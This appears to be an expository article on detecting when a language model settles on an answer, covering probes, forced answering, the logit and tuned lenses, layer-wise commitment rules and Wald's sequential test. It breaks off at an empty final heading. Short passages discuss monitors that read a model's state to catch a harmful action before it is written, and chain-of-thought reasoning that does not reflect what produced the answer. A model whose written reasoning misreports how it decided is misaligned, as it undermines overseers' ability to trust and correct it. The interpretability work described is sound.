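# Detecting when a language model has settled on an answer before stating it

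## What it means for a model to commit to an answer

Language models write text piece by piece, and many write out long reasoning before they answer. The model's internal state often favours the eventual answer well before the text contains it. Researchers use "commitment" for the moment when that preference settles, and they have several methods of locating it, which do not all measure the same thing. Some come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and others from attempts to make reasoning models cheaper to run.

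*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) follows the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 through a multiple-choice question about what Python 3 outputs for the line `print tuple[0]`, where the first element of `tuple` is the text "abcd". The older Python 2 displays abcd, but Python 3 requires parentheses after `print`, so the line is an error. While R1 worked, the researchers read its internal state with a probe, a small classifier they had trained to predict which option the model would eventually choose. The probe initially favoured option B, which follows the Python 2 rules, and gave it a probability of 90% once R1 had reasoned about each option. At step 38 (a step is one paragraph of reasoning), R1 turned to the difference between the two versions of Python, and both the written reasoning and the probe's prediction moved away from B.

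One could say that R1 decided at step 38, at some later step after which nothing changed, or only when it wrote down a letter. Someone who had stopped watching at step 37 would have said that it had already decided on B.

### Tokens, layers and two ways of timing

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes how a model produces them. The tokens so far determine the model's state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks either the highest-scoring token or one at random, weighted by the scores. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the process. The reasoning a model writes this way before its final answer is its chain of thought.

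Each turn of the cycle runs through a stack of layers. At every token position a transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer the model converts this vector into logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

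To compare two answers, researchers often use the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For two single-token answers, such as the letters B and C, the softmax denominator cancels and the log-odds is the difference between their logits, $z_B - z_C$. A log-odds of zero means the two answers are equally probable. A probability of 90% for B against everything else is a log-odds of about 2.2, and 99% is about 4.6. For answers longer than one token, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer's wording, and combine the wordings if there are several. On yes/no questions, they count a preference as firm only if the log-odds is at least 2 in either direction, or about 88% confidence.

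We can therefore measure when a model commits by depth and by token position. Depth is the number of layers the state has passed through in a single run of the model (a forward pass). Token position is how far the model has got in the text. Step 38 is a token position, but the probe also had to read a particular layer, and Boppana and colleagues could recover R1's final answer only from about layer 20 onwards.

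Looped language models, which send their state through the same layers several times before they emit a token, are a simple case of timing commitment by depth. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) defines a token's "decision iteration" as the first pass from which the top-ranked token never changes again. In three of the models, 76–89% of answer tokens met this criterion on the first pass. In another, Huginn, only 33% did, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes. These figures concern only the next token, which a model can settle on in the first few layers while it is still hundreds of words away from settling on an answer to the question.

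### Four senses of commitment

A commitment point is the layer or token position from which a model meets a stated criterion for having settled on its eventual answer. Its location depends on the criterion. People use "commitment" for four different claims, which are labeled in the table. A readout here is any procedure that turns an internal state into scores for the candidate answers.

| Label | Claim about an answer at a given point | How to test it |
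|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A readout can recover the answer from the model's state | Train a probe, or apply another readout, at that point |
| Available | The model would give the answer if it had to stop now | Cut the chain of thought there and demand an answer (forced answering) |
| Stable | The model's preference for the answer never changes again | Repeat the readout at every later point and find the last change |
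| Irreversible | No later text or computation would change the answer | Alter what comes later and see whether the answer survives |

R1 discussed each option in turn. Just before it wrote an option's name, its state had to contain whatever it needed to write that name, so a probe could detect the option even if R1 was about to reject it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured how large this effect can be. On a synthetic puzzle, they read the state of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe for the upcoming name was right 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer at the same positions was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. With another model, other questions and a different kind of probe, however, they could read the final answer more easily than the next name. Boppana and colleagues compared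 a probe with forced answers in a 14-billion-parameter relative of R1. The forced answers were about as accurate as the probe in the first half of the reasoning but less accurate in the second, when the state contained information about the answer that the model did not use if abruptly made to answer.

**An available answer may still change.** If someone had stopped R1 at step 37 and demanded a letter, it would probably have given B. Asking several times does not reliably prevent this mistake. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) waited until a small Qwen3 model had given the same forced answer at four consecutive paragraph breaks, then compared several ways of continuing from the same text. Returning the agreed answer at once was correct on 39.5% of the questions, compared with 53.2% when the model went on thinking. Ending the thinking but letting the model write out its answer normally gave 49.4%.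 Much of the loss therefore came from how the model was stopped rather than from the missing thought, so "what the model would say now" depends partly on how the answer is obtained.

Availability can also come and go. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, cut the reasoning of Olmo-3 models on addition problems at many points and asked for the sum at each cut. In many runs, the model gave the correct sum straight after the prompt, stopped giving it once the step-by-step working began, and gave it again near the end. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of runs in any condition had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later cut. Dalton does not conclude that the models forgot the sum in between; a half-finished column of digits may push the forced answer towards an intermediate result.

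Another difficulty is that the demand for an answer adds new text to the model's context. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number several questions later. Suppose the model picks its highest-scoring token at every turn until the last reply, which it draws at random. Repeated games then pass through identical states until the reveal but can end in different numbers, so the model cannot have already chosen the number it reveals. For the same reason, a forced answer of B at step 37 shows what R1 would say when asked at that point, but not that it had already chosen B. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) accepts this limit on its own method and calls the answer-forcing phrase "a soft intervention".

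**A stable preference can still be reversed.** If R1's preference never changed after step 38, that would describe only the one text R1 wrote. With a different continuation, it might have gone back to B. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested this kind of sensitivity in gpt-oss-20b as it chose moves in a small grid maze. They place commitment at the earliest point after which the forced choice stays the same for the rest of the reasoning. On average, the preferred move changed 6.0 times before that point. In a separate test, they added one sentence to the reasoning asserting that the runner-up move was correct. Even where the model's confidence in its eventual move was at least 95%, the added sentence switched its preference 62.5% of the time. Neutral sentences, across all confidence levels, changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of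 cases. The researchers chose these test points by confidence, not by position relative to commitment, so some may have come before the preference was stable.

Scalena and colleagues separated the text before and after commitment, which they place at the largest single jump in the model's confidence. On competition mathematics, they altered some of the numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written after the jump, then asked for the answer again. When they altered 20% of the numbers, 95% of the answers stayed the same, and when they altered half, 72% did. The same changes to the reasoning up to the jump left only 61% and 27% of the answers the same. Altering the later text therefore had much less effect, but it could still change an answer. No experiment can show that an answer is strictly irreversible, because nobody can try every possible continuation, so in practice "irreversible" means that the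 answer survived the particular disturbances tested.

These senses are easy to confuse in published figures. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts a model as committed from the first step at which its trial answer matches its final one, and puts 41–52% of reasoning tokens after that point. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counts from the last change in the forced answer and reports about 50%. The two figures measure different things. The first match shows only that the answer was available, and a model can match its final answer early, abandon it and return to it much later, as in Dalton's addition problems. On any single text, the first match comes no later than the last change, so counting from the first match gives the same amount of leftover reasoning or more.

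### Which answer, and which statement of it

All these definitions concern the answer the model eventually gives, whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether one sum was larger than another, and had it write a few lines before giving its verdict. In eight of the runs that ended in a wrong verdict, the model's preference settled on that verdict an average of 19 tokens before the verdict appeared. Some studies track the correct answer instead, which changes what commitment means. Under Dalton's criterion, a model that settles early and firmly on a wrong sum never counts as having committed.

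"Before stating it" is also ambiguous, because a chain of thought usually names the answer long before the final answer line. In a multiple-choice question, the model may mention every option within the first few paragraphs without endorsing any. When Boppana and colleagues had a second language model read R1's reasoning and predict its answer, they had to instruct it not to treat discussion of an option as a sign of preference. The final answer line also often repeats a conclusion that the reasoning has already reached. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 1,557 answers that the researchers had cut at the final answer line to predict, from the model's state, whether the answer would be right. In 871 of them (56%), the text before the cut already contained the correct conclusion. Earlier versions of the paper had described the test as "strictly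 pre-answer", and the later version withdraws that description.

A readout taken before the answer line could still be repeating an answer from the text, unless it was also taken before the answer's first mention. Choosing between these two reference points also changes the lead, which is the number of tokens between the commitment point and the first point where the answer can be read from the text. Okcu and colleagues found an explicit written choice of move in 753 of their decisions, and in 99.87% of those the preference had stabilised earlier, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The lead would be much smaller if measured to the first mention. Only 36% of the points they tested came before the reasoning first mentioned a move as a candidate decision, whereas the median commitment point lay 49% of the way through, so in many decisions the text had probably named some move before the preference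 settled. To check that the model was not just repeating its own text, they kept only the points before any such mention, and the probability of the eventual move rose in nearly the same way.

### Evidence, bounds and the uses of timing

Statisticians and psychologists have long described a decision as the accumulation of noisy evidence for one option over another. When the running total crosses a bound, the decision-maker stops and chooses. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is the statistical version of this idea, and the drift-diffusion model is the psychological one. A language model's log-odds could be treated as the running total, with each paragraph of reasoning pushing it up or down. In the Python question, the review of the options would have pushed the total for B up to about 2.2, and a bound at that level would have stopped R1 on an answer that it later dropped. With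 a higher bound, R1 might not have stopped until step 38. One difference is that crossing a bound ends the process in Wald's test and the drift-diffusion model, while a language model generally keeps writing.

That extra writing is one reason people want to detect when a model commits to an answer. Boppana and colleagues also gave R1 a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the eventual answer was above 90% from the outset. R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed flat. A reader who takes such a text as a record of how the model reached its answer is probably mistaken. Judging the text's faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, requires knowing whether the later text could still have changed the outcome,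 and a flat probe reading does not show this.

Detecting when a model has committed to an answer could also save computation. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B produced 54% of its thinking tokens on a set of hard problems, and 64% on a broader set, after its forced answer had changed for the last time. Stopping each run at that point would have kept every answer, but the last change can be identified only in retrospect. When Lorup stopped the model as soon as three consecutive forced answers agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points. Saving computation therefore requires online detection, which works while the model is still generating, but most published commitment points are identified retrospectively.

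Early warning has different requirements. If a model's state favours a harmful action several hundred tokens before the text reveals it, a monitor could interrupt the model or call in a person. The monitor only needs to be able to decode the preference, provided that false alarms are rare. The preference need not be irreversible, since a warning helps most while the outcome can still change.

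## Reading the model's preference at each layer

A model normally converts its state into token scores only after the last layer, but researchers can apply the same conversion after any earlier layer to see which answer the state would favour at that depth. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In one example, GPT-2 had to continue the text "We train GPT-3, an aut". An early guess was "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor"), and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive".

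### The logit lens, step by step

Suppose a prompt lists four lettered options and ends with "The answer is (", so that the next token should be a letter.

1. Choose one token for each candidate answer. Here these are the letters A to D. Many models have separate tokens for "B" with and without a space in front, and only the version that the model would write next is any use. For longer answers, such as the name of a city, researchers often take just the first token.
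2. Run the model once and save the residual stream vector $h_\ell$ at the last token of the prompt after each layer $\ell$. The model predicts its answer from this position.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and multiply by its output matrix $W_U$. This gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

4. Subtract one candidate's logit from the other's to get the log-odds at that layer, $\Delta_\ell = z^{(\ell)}_B - z^{(\ell)}_C$.
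5. Check that the scores at the last layer match the model's real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for every prompt. If they don't match, the code may have applied the normalisation twice.

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the final state is $h_\ell$ plus what the later layers add. The logit lens treats those later additions as zero. According to nostalgebraist, the result is still readable for two reasons. A layer can easily learn to pass its input on unchanged, which keeps all the layers in roughly the same format. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

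Log-odds compare only the two candidates, so B can lead C by a wide margin even when the model is unlikely to write either. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by adding up the probability of all 14 possible answers to their questions, which were family relations such as "daughter". The total became high only about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Before that depth, the sign of the log-odds may mean very little.

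A high score in the middle of the model can also disappear in later layers. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10. *Semantic Gravity Wells* gives a clear example from a 28-layer model that was instructed not to use a particular word. When the model avoided the word, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell. When the model used the word, the probability kept rising.

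### Bias and the tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the plain logit lens has a systematic error. They averaged the probability it gave to each token over many texts and compared this with the average in the model's real output. An unbiased lens would give matching averages. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the divergence between the real outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B is only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the token the model had just read instead of a plausible next one.

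A lens biased towards one answer token will show a preference unrelated to the question. This may have happened when Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, applied the logit lens to Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They placed the correct answer under each of the four letters in turn, which makes such a preference visible, and saw a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20. They suggested that it might come from how common the letter is in text.

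Belrose and colleagues concluded more broadly that a sequence of readings from a biased lens cannot be interpreted as a belief responding to new evidence. Nobody should be able to predict which way a rational observer's belief will move next, but a biased lens's readings drift predictably away from the tokens the lens favours and towards the model's real output. This bears on the idea of treating log-odds as accumulating evidence.

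Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$z^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. This greatly reduced the bias.

The tuned lens also makes it harder to time a decision. If layer 10 contains the facts that determine an answer, a trained correction might learn to predict the answer before the model has computed it, which would place the commitment point too early. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes recent criticism that, when a prompt requires unwritten intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip them and show the final answer. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites evidence that it does so more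 than the plain logit lens. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for a similar reason, since they wanted to know how close a state already was to a readable answer, not what it would become after more processing. A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses a matrix that estimates how a small change in the state would affect the output. The logit lens is the special case where that matrix leaves the state unchanged.

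The choice of lens often makes little difference when measuring only which answer is ahead. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the logit and tuned lenses agreed at least 99.2% of the time on whether a state favoured the correct answer, although the tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also found no significant effect from switching lenses in an exploratory test with 100 yes/no questions.

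But both lenses use the same output matrix, so they could easily miss the same things. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on only 75.6% of reasoning steps, and in the rest only Patchscopes found the correct answer. So the logit lens rarely detects a correct answer that Patchscopes misses, but it may detect the answer late.

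### Choosing a commitment layer

Even with a perfect lens, we would still need a rule for turning its readings into a commitment point. Suppose a model with eight layers finally answers B, and the lens gives these log-odds for B over C:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Depending on the rule, the model commits anywhere from the first layer to the seventh:

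| Rule | Commitment layer |
|---|---|
| First layer that favours the final answer | 1 |
| First log-odds of at least 2 | 4 |
| Largest rise from one layer to the next | 6 |
| Last change of sign | 6 |
| Log-odds of at least 2 from this layer onwards | 7 |

Of these rules, the first crossing of 2 is the most like a decision bound. We could apply it while the later layers were still running, whereas all the other rules need the complete set of readings. In this example, the first-crossing rule would have stopped one layer before the preference flipped to C.

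The largest-rise rule agrees with the last change of sign here, but only because it ignores falls. The biggest change of any kind is the drop of 2.4 at layer 5, which leaves the model favouring C. The rule also nearly always returns a layer, even when the readings wander up and down and no rise stands out. The last change of sign can depend on a trivial wobble around zero. Requiring a margin of 2 avoids this, but leaves some questions with no commitment layer, and the same margin may be stricter for one model than another. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the typical size of logits varies considerably even between models with similar numbers of parameters.

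Belrose and colleagues used a last-change rule they called prediction depth, which is the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. They expected questions with a high prediction depth to be ones the model had learned late in training, and tested this with Pythia 12B on 11 tasks. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens, but negative on two of them with the logit lens. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Only the lens differed, so changing it was enough to reverse the conclusion about which questions take more layers.

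### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied a largest-jump rule to whole sets of questions. They tested four models on four multiple-choice datasets, with 100 questions for each combination and four options per question. The models had to answer at once, without a chain of thought. At every layer, the researchers ranked the four letters by their logits, and then averaged the rank of whichever letter the model would finally choose. Call this average $\bar r_\ell$. It is 1 if the eventual answer is already on top for every question, and about 2.5 if the order is random. The hard decision layer is the one at which the average rank falls most:

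$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\left[\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\right]$$

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would pick out the layer where the model's preference shifts furthest away from the eventual answer, but its definition in words and its results both use the steepest fall.

The table gives the layer for each model, along with accuracies on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. All the accuracies come from the lens, and those in the last column are also the models' actual accuracies. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the "before" figure is for the preceding layer only or an average over all earlier layers.

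| Model | Total layers | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 (23 on SuperGPQA) | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 (33 on SuperGPQA) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The term "hard decision" fits Qwen best. At layer 25, its accuracy rises from guessing to its final level, and the average rank of its eventual answer falls from 2.42 to 1.01, so that answer ranks first on almost every question from then on. In Llama, the average rank only falls from 2.72 to 1.97 on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions. The average changes fastest at this layer, but Llama has not yet settled on an answer to many of the questions. The paper suggests that developers could remove the layers after the jump without losing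 accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, but going by the table, this would lower Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 17 percentage points.

The hard decision layer was the same across datasets for Qwen and Mistral. For Llama and Granite, it came later on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, though only by one layer for Granite. Llama's shift is hard to interpret because its accuracy on SuperGPQA was low throughout, with 0.41 at layer 23 and 0.32 at the end. After further training on similar questions, Llama's hard decision layer on SuperGPQA was 18 again.

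On QASC, a science dataset, the jump stayed at layer 25 when the researchers labelled Qwen's options with Arabic or Roman numerals instead of letters. With letters, accuracy rose only from 0.70 at that layer to 0.72 at the end. With Roman numerals, it rose from 0.57 to 0.77, so a good part of the improvement came after the supposed decision. The questions and options were the same, and the final accuracy was slightly higher, so the questions were no harder for Qwen. It probably needed more layers to produce the right label.

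### Choosing an option and finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and work out which letter goes with it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tried to separate these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, using school science questions. They trained probes to identify the winning option at two places in the prompt: the line break after the last option, and the words "Answer: (" just before the model replies. The probes could identify the winner in the middle layers at the line break, but at "Answer: (" they did poorly until the late layers, and then improved sharply.

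Next they shuffled the letters but left the options in their original order, so that the second option might now be labelled D. Probes at the line break still predicted the winning option's position in the list but not its letter, while probes near the reply predicted its letter but not its position. The models therefore seem to register a winning option soon after reading the list and look up its letter later. A logit lens that compares letters at the final position would detect only the second step.

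It is unclear whether the models use the early information. Wong and colleagues took the part of the state that the probes relied on and copied it from one run into another. This had almost no effect on the answer at the line break but a large effect at the final parenthesis. In another experiment, they copied the component that marked a single option as correct. In Llama, this restored 87% of the original answer's score advantage when they matched the options by letter, but essentially none when they matched them by content. We would expect the opposite if the first step were purely about content.

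Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar delay within a single token position. Olmo 7B Instruct has 32 layers, and when they replaced its state at layer 24 with the state from a run that had a different correct letter, its answer changed to match. The logit lens showed most of the rise in the letter's score only later, at layers 26 and 29. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X instead, the lens showed some probability for A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt, until an abrupt shift to the correct set at layer 29. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the answer's position in the list, and layer 29 encodes the token found there.

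It therefore seems likely that the chosen letter becomes readable at the hard decision layer, and that the model often makes the choice earlier. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not shuffle letters against options, so their data cannot confirm this or rule it out. But they also examined Qwen at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th token of its written solutions to maths word problems, where there were no options to choose between. The top-ranked token tended to settle around layer 25 there too, which would make sense if layer 25 is roughly where Qwen converts its computations into a next token, whatever that token is.

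### When a wrong answer leads first

Comparing words instead of letters avoids the labelling problem. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield, not the much larger Chicago. Other questions involved atypical animals (is a whale a mammal or a fish?), gender stereotypes about professions, and logical arguments whose conclusions clash with common beliefs. They used the logit lens to track the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one in 18 language models from six families, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters.

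They defined two measures. "Change of mind" is based on $m$, the lowest log-odds at any layer, which is where the wrong answer leads most. With $\Delta_L$ as the log-odds at the last layer,

$$\text{change of mind} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

If the correct answer wins in the end, this is simply the size of the wrong answer's biggest lead. "Time to decision" is the earliest layer from which the correct answer stays level or ahead:

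$$\text{time to decision} = \min\{\ell : \Delta_k \ge 0 \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

The paper prints a maximum here instead of a minimum, which, taken literally, would give the last layer for every question the model gets right. In the eight-layer example, if B is correct, the change of mind is 0.4 and the time to decision is 6. When a model never favours the correct answer, the paper sets the time to decision to the last layer, so an immediate and confident mistake counts as the slowest possible decision. The measure therefore gives a commitment point only for questions the model answers correctly.

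Both measures were generally higher when a question had a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind did not follow this pattern on the gender and logic questions. On the questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B favoured the big city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the big city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B always favoured the capital. Across all the questions, changes of mind were largest in mid-sized models.

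Lens bias could produce some of this. "Chicago" is a more common word than "Springfield", so a lens that is biased towards common words in the middle layers would make the model appear to switch answers. In the easier questions, the more common word was often the right answer (Paris, not Marseille). The researchers got similar results with the tuned lens for the models that had one, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out for the other models.

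Hu and colleagues then asked whether the path through the layers can predict how people handle the same questions. They had 56 people type the names of capitals, recording response times and backspace use, and another 41 choose between two cities. For the animals, they used earlier data on how people's mouse movements curved towards the wrong answer before reaching the right one. They first predicted the human data from the model's final output alone, including its confidence and uncertainty, and then added one measure of the path at a time. The added measure often improved the prediction, both when they started from the last layer and when they started from a middle one. Some combinations had almost no predictive value, and bigger models were not consistently better.

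These results suggest that the order in which answers take the lead across a model's layers carries some information that its output does not. Psychologists often explain such response times in people with the drift-diffusion model, but the correlations don't show that language models decide in the same way, since a question could slow people down and delay the model for different reasons.

### Do harder questions take more layers?

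We might expect a model to settle on an answer at a later layer when the question is harder. Curth and colleagues tested this with short family stories in which each sentence gives one relationship. In an easy example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model should complete with "daughter". Harder stories had chains of up to ten relationships, and the test used 100 stories of each length.

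In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on the short chains than on the long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for every length. Curth and colleagues contrast this with two earlier studies, by Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) and by Yi Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), which found no sign that models use more depth for harder problems. Those studies averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which could have hidden an effect on the one or two tokens that mattered.

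The commitment layer can depend heavily on what counts as the answer, as one of the larger models, Phi-4-Reasoning, shows. On the ten-step stories, the logit lens ranked the correct relation first in up to 50% of cases in the middle layers, but in only 10% at the last layer. The final top token was often a row of underscores, like a blank to fill in. A last-change rule applied to the whole vocabulary would have identified the layer where the model settled on that blank. Restricting the comparison to family relations avoids this, but then the "eventual answer" is not what the model would have written.

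These findings could be compatible with a hard decision layer that stays the same from everyday questions to graduate-level ones, if the jump in letter scores mostly reflects the step of producing a letter. The difficulty of the question then need not affect the jump much, and its effect would show up earlier, while the model is working out which option is right. The later jumps in Llama and Granite on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the four datasets, could be partly due to difficulty, but with 100 questions and low accuracy they could also be noise.

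Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) can change the layer at which an answer becomes readable. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama, found the jump at layers 25 and 18 on all four datasets, and took this as evidence that the architecture determines its position. However, they used only LoRA, a light method that trains small additions to the model's weights. Curth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on their family stories, using GPT-2 and Pythia models. With LoRA, the answers became readable at about the same depth as before, and long chains took no more layers than short ones. With full fine-tuning, the answers became readable much earlier, particularly in the larger models, and harder stories took more layers than easy ones. This is an extreme case, because the fully fine-tuned models also lost their general ability to produce language.

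## Choosing when the evidence is enough: the sequential probability ratio test

The logit lens gives no reason to call a model committed at the first layer where its log-odds reach 2, rather than 1 or 4. In the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), statisticians set such a bound by first deciding how often they are willing to be wrong, then calculating the bound from that.

### How Wald's test works

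Abraham Wald set out the test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). He developed it for factories that wanted to inspect fewer items, as Teng and Ertin recount in *Wald-Kernel* (2015). The test compares two hypotheses, $H_0$ and $H_1$, each of which assigns a probability (or a probability density) to every possible observation. After each observation $x_i$, the statistician takes the ratio of the two probabilities and adds its logarithm to a running total:

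$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable chance of choosing $H_1$ when $H_0$ is true, and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of the opposite mistake. The statistician

- chooses $H_1$ once $S_t \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$,
- chooses $H_0$ once $S_t \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, and
- takes another observation while the total is in between.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short derivation of these thresholds. If the test stops in favour of $H_1$ when the likelihood ratio reaches $B$, every sequence of observations that ends this way is at least $B$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. Summing over these sequences shows that the chance of choosing $H_1$ when it is true, $1-\beta$, is at least $B$ times the chance of choosing it when it is false, $\alpha$. So $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\beta)/B$,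 and Wald's threshold is the value of $B$ that makes this an equality.

For example, suppose the observations come from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of either +0.5 ($H_1$) or −0.5 ($H_0$). The log-likelihood ratio of an observation $x$ then works out as $x$ itself, so the running total is just the sum of the observations. Error rates of 5% in both directions put the thresholds at $\pm\ln 19$, or ±2.94. If $H_1$ is true, the total finishes near +2.94 in 95% of cases and near −2.94 in the other 5%, which averages 2.65. It climbs by 0.5 per observation on average, so the test takes about 2.65 / 0.5 = 5.3 observations. A test that fixes the number of observations in advance would need 11 for the same error rates. (If the steps become very small and frequent, the running total turns into the continuous path of the drift-diffusion model.)

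The figure of 5.3 assumes that the total lands exactly on a threshold. In this example a typical step is about a third of the distance to the threshold, so the total usually overshoots. The true average is between 6 and 7 observations, with an error rate nearer 3% than 5%. When the two target error rates differ, overshoot can also push one of the actual rates above its target. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that Wald's thresholds only guarantee that the two error rates sum to at most $\alpha + \beta$. To guarantee each rate separately, the test has to continue until the likelihood ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ or falls to $\beta$. At 5%, this raises the upper threshold for the total only from 2.94 to 3.00.

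The test's main attraction is its efficiency. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Such a test can't need fewer under one hypothesis even if it uses more under the other. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, that each hypothesis specifies that distribution completely, and that the statistician can continue for as long as necessary.

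### Turning layers into observations

To run the test across a model's layers, we need two hypotheses. For a question with candidate answers B and C, the natural hypotheses are that the model's final answer will be B and that it will be C. The observations are the lens readings, one per layer.

The likelihoods have to be estimated from data. A researcher could run the model on a large set of held-out questions, record the log-odds at every layer, and group the questions by the model's final answer. Each group then has its own distribution of readings at each layer. Suppose a new question gives a reading of 1.0 at layer 20, and readings close to 1.0 are three times as common there among the questions the model answered B as among those it answered C. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1.

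The lens reading compares the probabilities of two tokens given the model's state, while the likelihood ratio compares the probabilities of a reading given each possible final answer. If the lens is biased towards B, a reading of 1.0 might be equally common whether the model goes on to answer B or C, and so provide no evidence. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the test may choose B on up to 5% of the questions that the model will answer with C. If the model rarely answers B, these errors could make up much more than 5% of the test's B decisions.

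No published study appears to have applied Wald's test to lens readings in this way. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used the rankings of the options to locate their hard decision layer, without estimating likelihoods. Using the test to identify the layer at which a model commits to an answer is therefore a proposal, and most of the test's assumptions do not hold across layers.

### Counting the same evidence twice

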